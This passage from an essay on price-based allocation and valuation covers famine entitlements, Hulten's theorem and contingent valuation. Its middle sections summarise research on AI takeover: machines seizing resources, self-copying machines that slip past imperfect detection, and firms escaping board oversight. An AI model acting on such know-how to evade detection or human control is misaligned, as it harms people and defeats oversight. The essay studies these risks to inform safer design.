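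Nobody can observe the marginal utility of money directly, so Weitzman restates the result as 2V(ε) − σ², where σ² is the variance of all households' purchases at the market price and V(ε) is the part of that variance that remains among households with the same income. Prices do better if V(ε) is more than half of σ², which a designer could check with sales and income data.

That test measures need only within income groups. If poor people are also sicker on average, their extra need raises their purchases while their lack of money lowers them, and the test's result is too favourable to prices. The health insurer has a similar problem, because its model treats low spending as a sign of good health.

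Weitzman acknowledges that he also holds supply fixed, so a higher price cannot increase it. He ignores who receives the revenue, though he warns that this may matter more than anything else in the problem, since the money could go to flood victims or to an oil billionaire. He also forbids people to sell their rations. By the usual economic standard, resale makes both buyer and seller better off, but it may move the good to people who need it less. Weitzman therefore confines the argument to goods whose distribution society cares about for its own sake, such as basic food, shelter, medical care and legal aid. *Queues, Rations, and Market* (1987) extends the comparison to queues, where people spend time waiting to get the good.

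Later economists asked which rule would be best if the designer were not limited to these two. Daniele Condorelli's 2013 article *Market and non-market mechanisms for the optimal allocation of scarce resources* considers a designer who wants a good to reach people with certain traits, such as severe illness, but can see only what people would pay and some of their outward characteristics. The designer should sell to the highest bidders if willingness to pay reliably predicts the trait, but a lottery can do better if it does not.

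*Redistribution through Markets* (Piotr Dworczak, Scott Duke Kominers and Mohammad Akbarpour, 2021) studies a market where buyers and sellers differ in how much they value a good and how much they value money. The planner cannot see either directly and wants to maximise total utility, which the competitive price does not always do. If sellers are poorer than buyers on average, the planner does better by charging buyers more than sellers receive and paying the difference to all the sellers as equal lump sums. If people on the same side of the market are very unequal, and the planner can infer from their trading who is poor, it can be best to ration the good at a price where supply and demand do not match.

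These results give prices a larger role than the two-patient example might suggest. Among people with similar incomes, bids carry information about need that a designer would lose by ignoring them. Bids become a poor guide to need when they mostly reflect who has money.

### The Bengal famine of 1943

Amartya Sen's *Poverty and Famines* (1981) argues that people can starve in large numbers without a large fall in the food supply. His best-known case is the Bengal famine of 1943, in which he estimates that about three million people died. By his figures, the supply of food grains that year was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years, and 13% above the 1941 supply, when there was no famine.

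People's earnings bought less food. Wartime spending and speculation drove up the price of rice, which cost 13 to 14 rupees a maund (about 37 kilograms) in December 1942 and 37 rupees the following August. Farm labourers' wages did not keep up. Fishermen, craftsmen and barbers suffered too, because their customers spent what they had on rice. Sharecroppers, who received part of the crop, fared better than labourers who worked for cash, and the authorities supplied cheap food to workers in Calcutta.

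Sen uses the word entitlement for everything a person can lawfully obtain with what they own, grow, earn or receive from the state. People starve when their entitlement does not include enough food. The landless farmers in Coles and Hammond's model starve for this reason, and the Bengal famine suggests that this can happen in reality.

Peter Bowbrick argued in the 1980s that Sen had relied on weak crop statistics and greatly underestimated the shortage. The historian Mark Tauger later used research-station records to argue that a fungal disease had badly damaged the rice harvest of late 1942. Sen's approach still applies if the harvest was poor, because a shortage also causes hunger by raising prices beyond what some people can pay. The dispute matters more for the remedy. If Bengal had enough rice, giving money to labourers could have saved them with little risk to anyone else's survival.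 If rice was too scarce, their extra money would have raised the price further and left other people hungry instead, unless someone brought in more food.

Whichever side is right about the harvest, an optimiser that sent rice wherever it fetched the highest price would have passed over the labourers, because their willingness to pay fell behind that of other buyers as their need grew.

### When AI competes for land and energy

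In Bengal, the people who lost out were competing with other people. Some economists have asked what would happen if AI systems also used resources and human income fell by comparison.

Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, treats people and machines alike as entities that use up resources to maintain themselves or multiply, and that supply labour. Output Y depends on human labour, machine labour and a factor T that nobody can make more of, such as land or energy. The two groups use up everything the economy produces:

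Xʰ + Xᵐ = Y,

where Xʰ goes to people and Xᵐ to machines. An optimiser that maximises Y would count a gain in Xᵐ exactly as it counts a gain in Xʰ, so it could raise output while people's share fell to nothing.

Korinek describes which combinations of human and machine populations an economy could sustain. When machines are not very productive, they compete with people for resources, so supporting more machines means supporting fewer people. At higher productivity, machines can produce enough extra for both populations to grow over some range. Where the economy ends up depends on who controls resources. Machines could gain control within existing property rights, by being more productive or saving more patiently, or outside them, by using superior intelligence to extract income from others or by brute force. They would not need to be conscious to do any of this. Korinek concludes that an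 economy without people is possible.

The danger to people comes from T, because machines can make most goods cheaper but cannot make more land. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how the price of basic resources could rise until people could not afford necessities, even while the economy produced more. If machines used land and energy more efficiently than people did, there would also be pressure to divert both from human uses. The Darden School of Business's *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, which reports Korinek's views, describes people falling below subsistence in a modern version of the Malthusian catastrophe, in which population outgrows the food supply.

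There is little evidence that this has begun. Korinek lists several trends that fit his model, including labour's falling share of income, high pay for programmers and high land prices in Silicon Valley. According to the Darden School of Business, he treats firms such as Google and Facebook as early examples of artificial agents, and estimates that their part of the economy had grown at double-digit rates for a decade. But these firms have human shareholders, employees and customers, so their growth is not consumption by machines. More ordinary causes, such as the market power of large firms, could also explain these trends.

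*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models both possible directions. It subtracts from output the AI activity that nobody has verified as useful, which drains the economic surplus. If this activity grows too fast, it crowds out human consumption, and the losses may stay hidden until a sudden crash. In the stable case, AI agents produce enough to cover their own resource costs and pay for a large rise in human consumption.

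### Machines that copy themselves

In Korinek's model, people lose out to machines that command more resources. Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, reach a bleaker result in an economy where people own all the firms and the entire, fixed supply of electricity. Each firm runs one machine, whose software has a single setting, h. The first h units of output go into new machines with the same software, and the rest becomes goods for people. The efficient setting is h = 1, at which a machine replaces itself once and the rest of its output goes to consumption. People decide how much electricity each machine gets, so they can always unplug it.

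Suppose a copying error produces a few machines with h = 1.001. If buyers can read the setting exactly, the market can price such machines at zero. A firm that owns one then earns nothing from the extra copies, so it cuts the machine's electricity, and the faulty line never spreads. If buyers cannot tell machines apart, the faulty ones get as much electricity as the others, make slightly more copies in each generation and eventually dominate.

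Ely and Szentes are mainly interested in the case in between, where buyers see a noisy signal of how many copies a machine has made. They can be sure that a machine is faulty only if its signal falls outside the range that normal machines produce. Even if the market scrapped all the copies whenever that happened, the number of faulty machines would grow in each generation by a factor of

h × (1 − chance of detection).

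Suppose the errors in the signal range up to 0.1 in either direction, and their probability falls linearly with their size. A machine with h = 1.05 gets caught one time in eight, and its line shrinks by about 8% per generation. A machine with h = 1.001 gets caught only once in 20,000 times, so its line grows by nearly 0.1% per generation. More precise signals lower the threshold, but some deviations will always be small enough to get through.

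Ely and Szentes prove that the only stable equilibrium is then one in which machines make only machines and humans consume nothing. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, call this "a stark failure of the first welfare theorem". In this equilibrium, electricity and machines have a price of zero. People still own everything but earn no income from it.

The result depends on several strong assumptions. Each machine must put its own software into the machines it builds, and nobody can correct that software. The chance of detection must also shrink faster than the fault does. Ely and Szentes ensure this by assuming that the probability of an error falls smoothly to zero at the edge of the range. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, a machine with h = 1.001 would get caught about once in 200 times, and scrapping its copies would be enough to contain it.

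Simple copying errors would also be easy to find, because an engineer can check whether two files are identical without understanding either. The model fits better where each AI system trains a new one, because there is then no original to compare the new system with. Ely and Szentes mention AI training AI as a present-day example. Their proof compares points where the economy could settle, but not how long it would take to move between them, so it leaves open whether people would notice their consumption falling and step in. Markets are the only safeguard in the model, which has no inspectors, recalls or bans.

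### The production web

Andrew Critch's 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes a similar outcome arising from competition between companies. In its main story, firms adopt software that manages their staff and finances better than people can, and firms that are slow to automate fall behind. The automated firms in mining, construction, utilities and manufacturing trade more and more with each other, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Each firm's aim is roughly to maximise production in its industry.

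People benefit from this for a long time because the firms sell them many cheap goods. The low prices also make competition law harder to enforce, since authorities look for harm to consumers and it is hard to show any. Boards gradually lose track of what their companies are doing. By the time people realise that the firms' aims conflict with human survival, they depend on the firms too heavily to shut them down. The firms then use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

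Critch tells the story in three versions, changing which jobs firms automate first and whether banks keep up. All three end the same way because competitive pressure to produce drives them. He concludes that making each AI system care about people may not be enough, and that reducing this pressure may also be necessary.

The story is least convincing where firms stop serving their owners, because an AI manager that worked for shareholders would keep paying them and make sure they could eat. Critch's account of competition may partly explain why firms would stop. A board that insists on checking decisions slows its company down, so it may give up the checks one by one to keep pace, even if every board would prefer that all boards kept them. A firm that reinvests everything will also outgrow one that pays dividends.

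A simple calculation shows how much that second point matters. Two firms of equal size each earn 10% a year on their capital. One reinvests everything, and the other pays its human owners 1% of its capital each year and so grows at 9%. After a century, the dividend is about 5,500 times as large as at the start, and it buys about 5,500 times as much of any good that machines can make at a constant price. But suppose the price of land rises in step with the two firms' combined capital, which has grown about 9,700-fold. The dividend then buys only 57% as much land as it did at first, and the figure keeps falling. Supporting its owners costs the second firm little, but whether they are safe depends on how much land they need to live.

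### Owning capital and sharing income

People who cannot earn a living from work could still live on what they own. Wages might also hold up if there is always some work that machines cannot do or that people prefer other people to do. But many people own little besides their ability to work, and rising returns to capital would not help them unless someone first gave them capital. In the dividend example, landowners would be much safer than shareholders because they could get food without outbidding the machines. One of Korinek's proposals applies this idea by reserving certain property rights for humans. In Ely and Szentes's model, ownership does not protect people even when they own everything, so a remedy there would have to control which machines get built.

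States could also redistribute income. Korinek proposes a regular payment large enough for people to live on, and notes that technology may make subsistence cheaper. But a payment fixed in money can lose much of its value within months if food prices rise, as they did in Bengal, so to protect people it would have to rise with the cost of necessities. Korinek's third option is to steer technological progress itself. He believes that progress could make everyone better off but, according to the Darden School of Business, he sees a lack of political will to share the gains.

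Both replies change who has money, which changes the weights in a market's social welfare function. They can work, and they would preserve the benefits of prices. However, the designer of a single optimiser usually controls neither taxes nor property rights. If the transfers do not happen, software that allocates medicine by willingness to pay will still give the dose to the patient with 100,000. To prevent this, its designer can add distributional weights, which count a poor person's gains more heavily, or allocate the medicine by some other rule.

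## Why prices understate goods needed for survival

A price reflects the value of the last unit sold, not of the whole supply. This explains why diamonds cost far more than water even though water is far more useful, a puzzle Adam Smith described in *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776. Suppose a household uses 400 litres of tap water a day. It drinks and cooks with the first ten litres, which it would give up almost anything to keep, and sprinkles the last few on the lawn. Every litre sells for what the lawn water is worth, so the day's supply may cost about a euro. Diamonds are so scarce that even the last one sold goes to someone willing to pay a lot for it.

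Herman Daly (2007), in *Ecological Economics and Sustainable Development*, revives a paradox that the Earl of Lauderdale described in 1819. Lauderdale distinguished public wealth, meaning everything useful or delightful that people want, from private riches, which include only those things that are also scarce. Clean water that anyone can take from a stream is public wealth but has no price. If the stream becomes polluted and people have to buy water, private riches grow although everyone is worse off. An optimiser that maximises the market value of an economy's goods could therefore score higher by making an essential good scarce.

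### Hulten's theorem

Economists often judge how much an industry matters by its sales as a share of GDP. A theorem that Charles Hulten published in 1978 shows when this is right. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, state it as

change in log Y = Σ λᵢ × (change in log Aᵢ),

where Y is total output, Aᵢ is the productivity of producer i, and λᵢ is that producer's sales divided by GDP. Small changes in logs are nearly the same as percentage changes. If an industry with sales of 3% of GDP becomes 1% less productive, total output falls by about 0.03%.

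The result follows from the first welfare theorem. In an efficient economy, the price of a good equals the value of one more unit, so the value of a small loss is the quantity lost times the price. Moving workers and materials in response makes almost no difference at first, because they were already about equally valuable in every use. For a small shock, it also doesn't matter how easily people can do without the good.

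Baqaee and Farhi show that an industry's sales can be a poor guide to the damage a large shock to it would do. Walmart and electricity production each have sales of roughly 4% of US GDP, so by Hulten's theorem equal shocks to them should do equal damage. But other shops could serve many of Walmart's customers, while few businesses could run for long without electricity. In general, firms within an industry can replace each other more easily than one industry can replace another. An industry's share of sales is therefore most misleading when the whole industry fails.

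The theorem becomes inaccurate as the shock grows because λᵢ changes. When a good has poor substitutes, its price rises by a larger percentage than its quantity falls. People then spend a larger share of their income on it, and each further cut in supply does more damage than the one before. Baqaee and Farhi apply this to the oil shocks of the 1970s. Oil's original share of sales implies a loss of 0.23% of world output, but including the observed rise in that share increases the estimate to 0.61%.

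### Cutting the food supply by 80%

Suppose food is 3% of output and its elasticity of substitution with everything else is 0.2, so if food becomes 10% more expensive relative to other goods, people reduce the ratio of food to other goods they consume by only about 2%. If the food supply falls by 80%, multiplying food's share by that fall gives a loss of 3% × 80% = 2.4% of output.

The constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) formula, which Baqaee and Farhi use, gives a very different answer. If workers cannot move between industries,

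Y = (0.03 × F^((θ−1)/θ) + 0.97)^(θ/(θ−1)),

where F is the fraction of the food supply that remains, Y is the fraction of output that remains, and θ is the elasticity of substitution. With θ = 0.2, the two exponents are −4 and −1/4. Since 0.2^−4 is 625,

Y = (0.03 × 625 + 0.97)^(−1/4) = 0.47,

which is a loss of about 53%. The table gives the results for other cuts.

| Food lost | Output lost, by share | Output lost, by CES formula | Relative price of food | Food's share of spending |
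|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 1.7 times as high | 4.5% |
| 50% | 1.5% | 8.9% | 32 times as high | 33% |
| 80% | 2.4% | 53% | 3,125 times as high | 95% |
| 90% | 2.7% | 76% | 100,000 times as high | 99.7% |

The two methods give nearly the same result for a 10% cut. But when very little food is left, the 0.97 in the formula hardly matters, and Y is roughly 2.4 × F. Output then falls in proportion to food and reaches zero when food does, however many other goods there are.

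The loss of output depends heavily on the elasticity, θ. An 80% cut in food reduces output by about 70% if θ is 0.1, 11% if θ is 0.5 and 5% if θ is 1. At θ = 1, the Cobb–Douglas case, food's share of spending never changes and Hulten's theorem is exact in logs for shocks of any size. Baqaee and Farhi cite several studies that find elasticities well below 1 between the inputs firms use, at least in the short run, but those studies cover ordinary business conditions, not famines.

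How far output falls also depends on whether people can switch to producing food. Suppose that each farm worker produces 80% less but anyone can move into farming. Baqaee and Farhi's formula for this case implies that farming's share of the workforce grows from 3% to 10%. Food output then falls by a third instead of 80%, and total output by about 9%. Such a shift would take years, and the calculation assumes that labour is all farming needs. If an optimiser has paved over farmland or drained an aquifer, extra workers can make up only part of the loss.

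In another respect, 53% is too low. The formula describes an average consumer who can live on any amount of food above zero, but real people die if they eat less than a minimum amount.

### The dispute over farming's share of GDP

Some economists have used farming's small share of output to argue that climate change would do little economic damage. *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (Keen, Lenton and colleagues, 2021) traces the first numerical estimate to a 1991 paper by William Nordhaus. He classed about 3% of US output, including farming and forestry, as highly sensitive to climate, another 10% as moderately sensitive, and 87% as negligibly affected. He estimated that 3°C of warming would cost about 0.25% of national income. He raised this to around 1% to allow for what he could not measure, an adjustment he called "purely ad hoc", and doubted that the total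 would exceed 2%.

*When Smart People Make Dumb Mistakes* (Daly 2007, first published in 2000) collects three versions of the argument. *Science* magazine quoted Nordhaus in 1991 as saying that there was "no way to get a very large effect on the US economy", because farming was just 3% of output. Wilfred Beckerman wrote in 1995 that even a 50% fall in farm output would cut national output by only 1.5%. Thomas Schelling argued in 1997 that a drastic fall in farm productivity would raise the cost of living by one or two percent, and that incomes would probably have doubled by then.

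Daly replies that a share of national output measures the importance of small changes only. Demand for food barely responds to its price, so in a famine the price would soar and farming's share could rise from 3% to 90%. The CES example gives a similar share of 95% after an 80% cut. Daly also objects to treating a dollar of food and a dollar of information services as interchangeable, since hungry people have little use for the second. He writes that a building's foundation may be 3% of its height, but nobody can replace it by adding 3% to the top.

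Under the same assumptions, halving the food supply reduces output by 8.9%, about six times Beckerman's figure. If farm productivity halves instead and workers can move freely into farming, the loss is 2.7%, which is closer to his estimate. A rich country could also import food, but Keen and colleagues point out that trade offers less protection if climate change damages harvests in the exporting countries too.

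Keen and colleagues also dispute the 87%. In their view, Nordhaus treated industries as safe from climate change because they operate indoors. Floods and fires can destroy factories, extreme heat can make the places where people work uninhabitable, and manufacturers need energy and raw materials from outside. They report that 11 of the 18 studies cited in the economics chapter of a 2014 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change used Nordhaus's method.

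Daly's argument and the CES calculation show that farming's share of GDP is not enough to determine whether climate change will do little damage, because that share is a good guide only if harvests fall slightly. Neither shows how much climate change will reduce harvests.

### Raising the value of ecosystems as they become scarce

Food has a market price that can rise, but many benefits of ecosystems, such as the water a forest purifies, have no market price. Governments that want to count these benefits have to estimate what people would be willing to pay for them. *Accounting for the increasing benefits from scarce ecosystems* (Drupp, Hänsel and colleagues, 2024) criticises most official guidance for assuming that this value will stay the same for decades. As people get richer, they want more television shows and more trips to national parks. Companies can make more shows, but the supply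 of parks does not grow with demand, so parks become more valuable relative to shows.

Drupp and colleagues propose raising the value each year by

ξ × (growth of income per person − growth of the ecosystem service).

Here ξ is the percentage by which willingness to pay rises when income rises by 1%. The suggested default is 1. If income grows by 2% a year and a forest's services stay constant, their value rises by 2% a year, so a benefit worth €1 million a year today is worth about €7.2 million a year after a century. If the services shrink by 1% a year, the value of each remaining unit rises by 3% a year.

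The adjustment makes a large difference to long-term decisions. Analysts usually discount future benefits, counting them for less the further off they are. At a discount rate of 2%, a 2% annual rise in value offsets the discounting. Drupp and colleagues calculate that this rise increases the present value of a century of constant ecosystem services by 131%. The increase is more than 140% if global forest area continues to decline, and more than 1,200% for biodiversity if the Living Planet Index, a measure of wildlife populations, continues to decline.

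Choosing ξ requires some judgement. Valuation studies suggest values of 0.4 to 0.8, while some experts have used values of up to 2. Drupp and colleagues chose 1 as a compromise, in line with how governments already value travel time and reductions in the risk of death.

In the CES framework, ξ equals 1/θ, so the default corresponds to the Cobb–Douglas case, in which the share of spending stays constant however scarce the good becomes. If an ecosystem service were as hard to replace as food is in the example, ξ would be 5. The default may work well for the gradual decline of parks and woodland, but it would greatly undervalue pollinators or groundwater if a region's food supply depended on them. Drupp and colleagues acknowledge that elasticities probably differ between ecosystems, and that losing ecosystems may slow income growth.

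### When rising prices correct the optimiser

A defender of price-based objectives can reply that an optimiser would never cut the food supply by 80%, because the price of food would rise and make further cuts unprofitable. The mathematics supports this for gradual changes, because Hulten's theorem is accurate for each small cut. An optimiser that updated food's share of sales after every 1% cut would calculate a total loss very close to the full 53%.

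Suppose an optimiser can convert farmland to another use that earns 20% more per hectare at today's prices. If food output is proportional to farmland and the elasticity is again 0.2, losing about 3.6% of food output raises the price of food by 20%. An optimiser that responds to current prices stops converting land at that point. Traders who foresee a shortage and store grain can make it stop sooner, since their purchases raise the price before the shortage arrives.

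Delayed data can prevent this correction. If the same optimiser checks prices once a year and can convert 30% of the land in that time, food will cost about six times as much by the next check. Until then, each conversion looks as profitable as the first. Incomplete information can also make Hulten's theorem fail. *Rigidity and default in production networks* (2026) models indebted firms that have only partial information about the shocks affecting production. In this model, the theorem generally fails even in a Cobb–Douglas economy, where it would otherwise be exact. The firms' debts help determine whether the damage is larger or smaller than an industry's share of sales implies.

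A price rise also comes too late if nobody can undo the loss. Keen, Timothy Lenton and colleagues cite research by Lenton and others which found that 1 to 2°C of warming could tip the Greenland ice sheet into irreversible decline. The ice would take more than 300 years to melt completely, and Nordhaus cited such long timescales as a reason to leave tipping points out of his model. Keen and colleagues reply that he confused how long the ice takes to melt with how long people have to prevent it. Nobody trades coastal land for delivery in 2300, and the people who would want to buy it are not yet alive, so today's prices do not reflect damage that markets for future goods could in theory signal.

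Even a prompt and accurate price rise does not protect buyers who cannot pay, as the Bengal famine showed.

An optimiser can rely on the price of an essential good when its plan affects a small part of the supply, its price data are recent, people can reverse the change before a shortage does lasting harm, and those who need the good can afford it. A plan to convert a third of a region's farmland fails the first condition, whatever price the optimiser uses. The optimiser's designer would need to estimate the value of the whole amount at risk, or limit how much land the optimiser may convert before someone checks the effect on food supplies.

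## Putting a money value on goods that have no price

An optimiser whose objective adds up money can count clean air or a quiet night only if its designer enters a value for them. Economists estimate such values in two ways. Revealed-preference methods infer them from what people do, such as accepting higher pay for a dangerous job or paying more for a house on a quiet street. Stated-preference methods ask people in surveys what they would pay. Both rely on willingness to pay or willingness to accept, so they give less weight to the preferences of people with little money. QALYs and WELLBYs instead count years of health and points of life satisfaction, respectively.

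### From an omitted attribute to a number

The usual procedure is to list the affected goods, define the change in each, choose a valuation method, estimate the value and report a range. Suppose a parcel company's route planner minimises fuel and wages, and sends 20 lorries a night through a district of 400 homes. Its objective omits goods such as the residents' sleep and the safety of people crossing the road. Listing these goods separately helps the designer avoid counting the same harm twice.

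The change to be valued is from no lorries a night to 20, and its cost to residents is much easier to estimate than the value of sleep. House prices are a reasonable source for the estimate because people who buy a home also buy the quiet around it. Suppose homes on streets with this much night traffic sell for 2% less than similar homes elsewhere. If the average home is worth €300,000, each loses €6,000, and the district's 400 homes lose €2.4 million in total. That loss covers all future years, so at an interest rate of 4% it is equivalent to €96,000 a year. Dividing by 7,300 trips a year gives about €13, which the designer adds to the cost of each night trip through the district.

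If the evidence supports a price difference of between 1% and 3%, the cost per trip is between about €7 and €20. A €5 detour is then worth taking at any value in that range, and a €25 detour is worth taking at none. The designer needs a better estimate only for detours that cost between about €7 and €20.

### What jobs, houses and journeys reveal

Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* defines the value of a statistical life as what people would pay for a lower risk of death, divided by the size of the reduction. Wage-risk studies divide the extra pay that workers get for taking on a higher risk of death by the size of the increase. Researchers compare pay in jobs with different death rates, and use statistics to remove the effect of education, experience and other influences on pay.

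Suppose 10,000 workers each accept an extra $1,000 a year for a job that adds 1 in 10,000 to their annual risk of death. Together they receive $10 million, and on average one more of them dies each year. The value of a statistical life is therefore

$1,000 ÷ (1/10,000) = $10 million.

None of these workers has agreed to die for $10 million. The figure is a marginal value, like the price of a loaf, and it becomes misleading when the risk to each person is large. To see how misleading, take a worker with $2 million in lifetime wealth, whose utility is 5 + ln(wealth ÷ $2 million) if they live and zero if they die. The payment that would make up for an added risk r is then

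$2 million × (e^(5r/(1−r)) − 1).

| Added risk of death | $10 million × risk | Payment the worker would need |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 1 in 100 | $100,000 | $104,000 |
| 1 in 10 | $1 million | $1.5 million |
| 1 in 2 | $5 million | $295 million |

No payment would be enough to compensate someone for certain death. But an optimiser that counts each expected death as a $10 million loss treats a 1-in-10,000 risk of death for each of 10,000 people the same as the certain death of one of them.

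Wage data have other weaknesses. The method assumes that workers know the risks and can choose between jobs. Someone with few options may take dangerous work for no extra pay, and an analyst would then infer from the data that they hardly mind the danger. Dangerous jobs are often dirty or exhausting as well, so part of the extra pay may be for those conditions rather than the risk. People who choose such jobs may also worry less about danger than the children and old people whose air a regulator wants to clean. Even so, there is plenty of evidence. According to Resources for the Future, the latest review by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, published in 2025, compared 277 studies covering 49 countries.

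House-price studies have to separate the value of the good being studied from the value of everything else about a place. Polluted cities often have well-paid jobs, which push up house prices and can make it look as if buyers like dirty air. In *Does Air Quality Matter?* (2005), Kenneth Chay and Michael Greenstone avoided this problem by using the US Clean Air Act. In the 1970s, the federal government forced counties above a pollution limit to cut emissions and regulated the rest much less strictly. Chay and Greenstone found that a 1% fall in airborne particles raised house prices by 0.2% to 0.35%, and that the improvement in the strictly regulated counties was worth about $45 billion to homeowners. Buyers can only pay for benefits they know about, so these prices would not reflect any illness that people did not connect with the air.

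The travel-cost method treats the cost of a journey as the price of a visit. The economist Harold Hotelling proposed it to the US National Park Service in 1947.

| Cost of a visit | Visits a year | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|
| €10 | 400 | €8,000 |
| €20 | 300 | €4,500 |
| €30 | 200 | €2,000 |
| €40 | 100 | €500 |

Visits fall by 100 for every €10 of travel cost. If people in the four zones have similar tastes, an entry fee of €10 would cut visits from the nearest zone from 400 to 300, and a fee of €40 would end them. The surplus for that zone is the triangle between its demand curve and the cost of the journey, or ½ × 400 × €40 = €8,000. Adding the zones gives €15,000 a year for a park that earns no revenue. The estimate is too high if people who love the park have moved close to it, and it also depends on the value the analyst puts on an hour of travel.

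None of these methods measure what a place is worth to people who will never go there but want it to stay intact. Economists call this passive-use value, and they need surveys to estimate it.

### The Exxon Valdez and Deepwater Horizon surveys

The tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil into Prince William Sound, Alaska, in 1989. The state hired Richard Carson and colleagues to estimate the dollar value of the harm to Americans, most of whom would never see the place. Their method, contingent valuation, asks people how they would choose if they could buy a good that no market sells.

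Interviewers visited a random sample of households across the country and spoke to 1,043 people. They described the spill with maps and photographs, then explained a plan to prevent a second such spill over the next ten years by having two Coast Guard ships escort every tanker through the sound. They told each respondent that the plan would cost their household a one-time federal tax of either $10, $30, $60 or $120, and asked whether they would vote for it. They then named a higher price to those who had said yes and a lower one to those who had said no.

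Fewer people vote yes as the price rises, so the answers trace out a demand curve. The median household would pay about $31, or $2.8 billion across roughly 91 million households. Using the median was cautious, because the mean was much higher. Exxon settled with the state and federal governments in 1991 for about $1 billion.

*Putting a value on injuries to natural assets* (2017), by Richard Bishop, Kevin Boyle, Carson and colleagues, reports a survey carried out after the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. The survey again asked people to vote on a programme to prevent a similar spill, funded by a one-time tax. One group read about oiled marshes, dead birds and lost recreation, and would pay $136 per household on average. The other group read about the same harm plus injuries to dolphins, deep-water corals, young fish and sea turtles, and would pay $153. The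 higher figure gives a national total of $17.2 billion. BP's settlement, which a court approved in 2016, included up to $8.8 billion for damage to natural resources, which the government based on the cost of restoring them.

### How far to trust the answers

The second version of the Deepwater Horizon survey addressed a problem found in an earlier study. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues, with funding from Exxon, asked people what they would pay to stop migratory birds from dying in open ponds of waste oil. Separate groups were told that 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds would die, and their average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Because the amounts barely changed with the number of birds, they may express general concern about wildlife, and an optimiser that used them would assign almost no value to saving another 198,000 birds.

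The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) asked a panel of experts, chaired by Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, whether courts should use such surveys. The panel concluded in 1993 that a well-run survey was reliable enough to be the starting point for assessing damages. It recommended in-person interviews, a yes-or-no vote, and a reminder that money spent on this good would not be available for others. It also wanted each survey to test whether people would pay more for more of the good.

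Carson argues that the bird study did not follow good practice. Its researchers recruited shoppers at malls, who filled in a form by themselves. The researchers also told people that the birds at risk were much less than 1%, less than 1%, or about 2% of the population, so all three losses may have looked small. He points out that in most surveys that test for scope, people say they would pay more for a larger amount of the good.

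Jerry Hausman replied in *Contingent Valuation: From Dubious to Hopeless* (2012) that a test is too easy if a survey passes whenever people would pay any amount more for more of a good. A stricter test would ask one group what they would pay for good A, a second what they would pay for good B once A is in place, and a third what they would pay for both. The first two amounts should add up to the third, but researchers have rarely checked this. The Deepwater Horizon survey passes the easier test, but an outsider cannot tell whether another $17 for the dolphins, corals, fish and turtles is too little.

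Hausman also objects that people promise more than they pay. In 2005, James Murphy and colleagues compared hypothetical with actual payments across 28 studies and found that the hypothetical ones were 35% higher at the median, with a few far higher. But in 1996, Carson and colleagues collected 616 comparisons between survey values and revealed-preference values for similar goods, and the survey values were about 11% lower on average. This supports using surveys to value parks and fishing trips. It is weaker evidence for surveys of passive-use value, because there is no behaviour to compare the answers with.

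Critics also point to the gap between willingness to pay and willingness to accept. John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell reviewed 45 studies in 2002 and found that people wanted about seven times as much to give something up as they would pay to get it. Hausman takes such gaps as a sign that respondents have no stable preferences for the survey to measure. But income explains part of the gap, because it limits what people can bid but not what they can ask, as with the poorer patient and the last dose of medicine. Michael Hanemann showed in 1991 that the gap can also be large when a good has no close substitute.

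The NOAA panel preferred willingness to pay because it gives the lower figure, which is cautious in a lawsuit where the defendant must pay the damages. In an optimiser's objective, the lower figure means a smaller penalty for destroying the good. If residents already have a right to quiet nights, the relevant amount is the compensation they would accept for losing them, and a designer who uses willingness to pay has in effect given that right to the parcel company.

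Hausman would leave such decisions to experts and public officials, since he thinks a bad number is worse than none. But officials still have to weigh the coast against the cost of protecting it, and without a survey they may know little about what the public wants. For familiar goods, survey answers match people's behaviour well enough to be useful. For passive-use values, a designer should treat the answers as evidence that the value is well above zero, and check whether the decision changes across a very wide range of possible values.

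### Services that people use for free

Many digital services are free, so they contribute little to GDP apart from the advertising they sell. Ruan (2026) observes in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that the price of an abundant digital good can approach zero even when its benefit is immense. Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers tried to measure that benefit in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being* (2019). They asked each participant to choose once between keeping a service and giving it up for a stated sum. By varying the sum across thousands of people, they could find the amount at which half would give the service up.

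Some of the choices about Facebook were real. The researchers said they would pick a few participants at random, pay those who had agreed to stop using Facebook for a month, and check that they did. The median amount was about $48 a month in 2016 and $38 in 2017. The choices about broader categories were hypothetical, and the median amounts for a year without each were as follows.

| Service | Median amount to give it up for a year |
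|---|---|
| Search engines | $17,530 |
| Email | $8,414 |
| Digital maps | $3,648 |
| Online video | $1,173 |
| Social media | $322 |

These figures measure the value of a whole service, which a price based on the last unit cannot do. Adding them together does not give the value of the internet, because each figure is for losing one service while the others remain available. Someone who has already lost email may want far more compensation for losing messaging too.

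Brynjolfsson, Collis and three other economists used the same approach to define GDP-B, a version of GDP that includes the benefits of new and free goods. They estimate that counting Facebook would have added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to US growth from 2004. GDP-B adds consumer surplus to ordinary GDP, so a designer could use it as a template for correcting an output target.

The amount people would accept to leave a social network can be a poor measure of how much good it does. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked US students about TikTok in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023). The average user wanted $59 to leave it for four weeks while everyone else stayed, but would have paid $28 for all students at their university, themselves included, to leave together. Much of the $59 was compensation for being left out. An optimiser that added up such amounts would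 credit TikTok with a large benefit, although many users wished it did not exist.

### Language models as survey respondents

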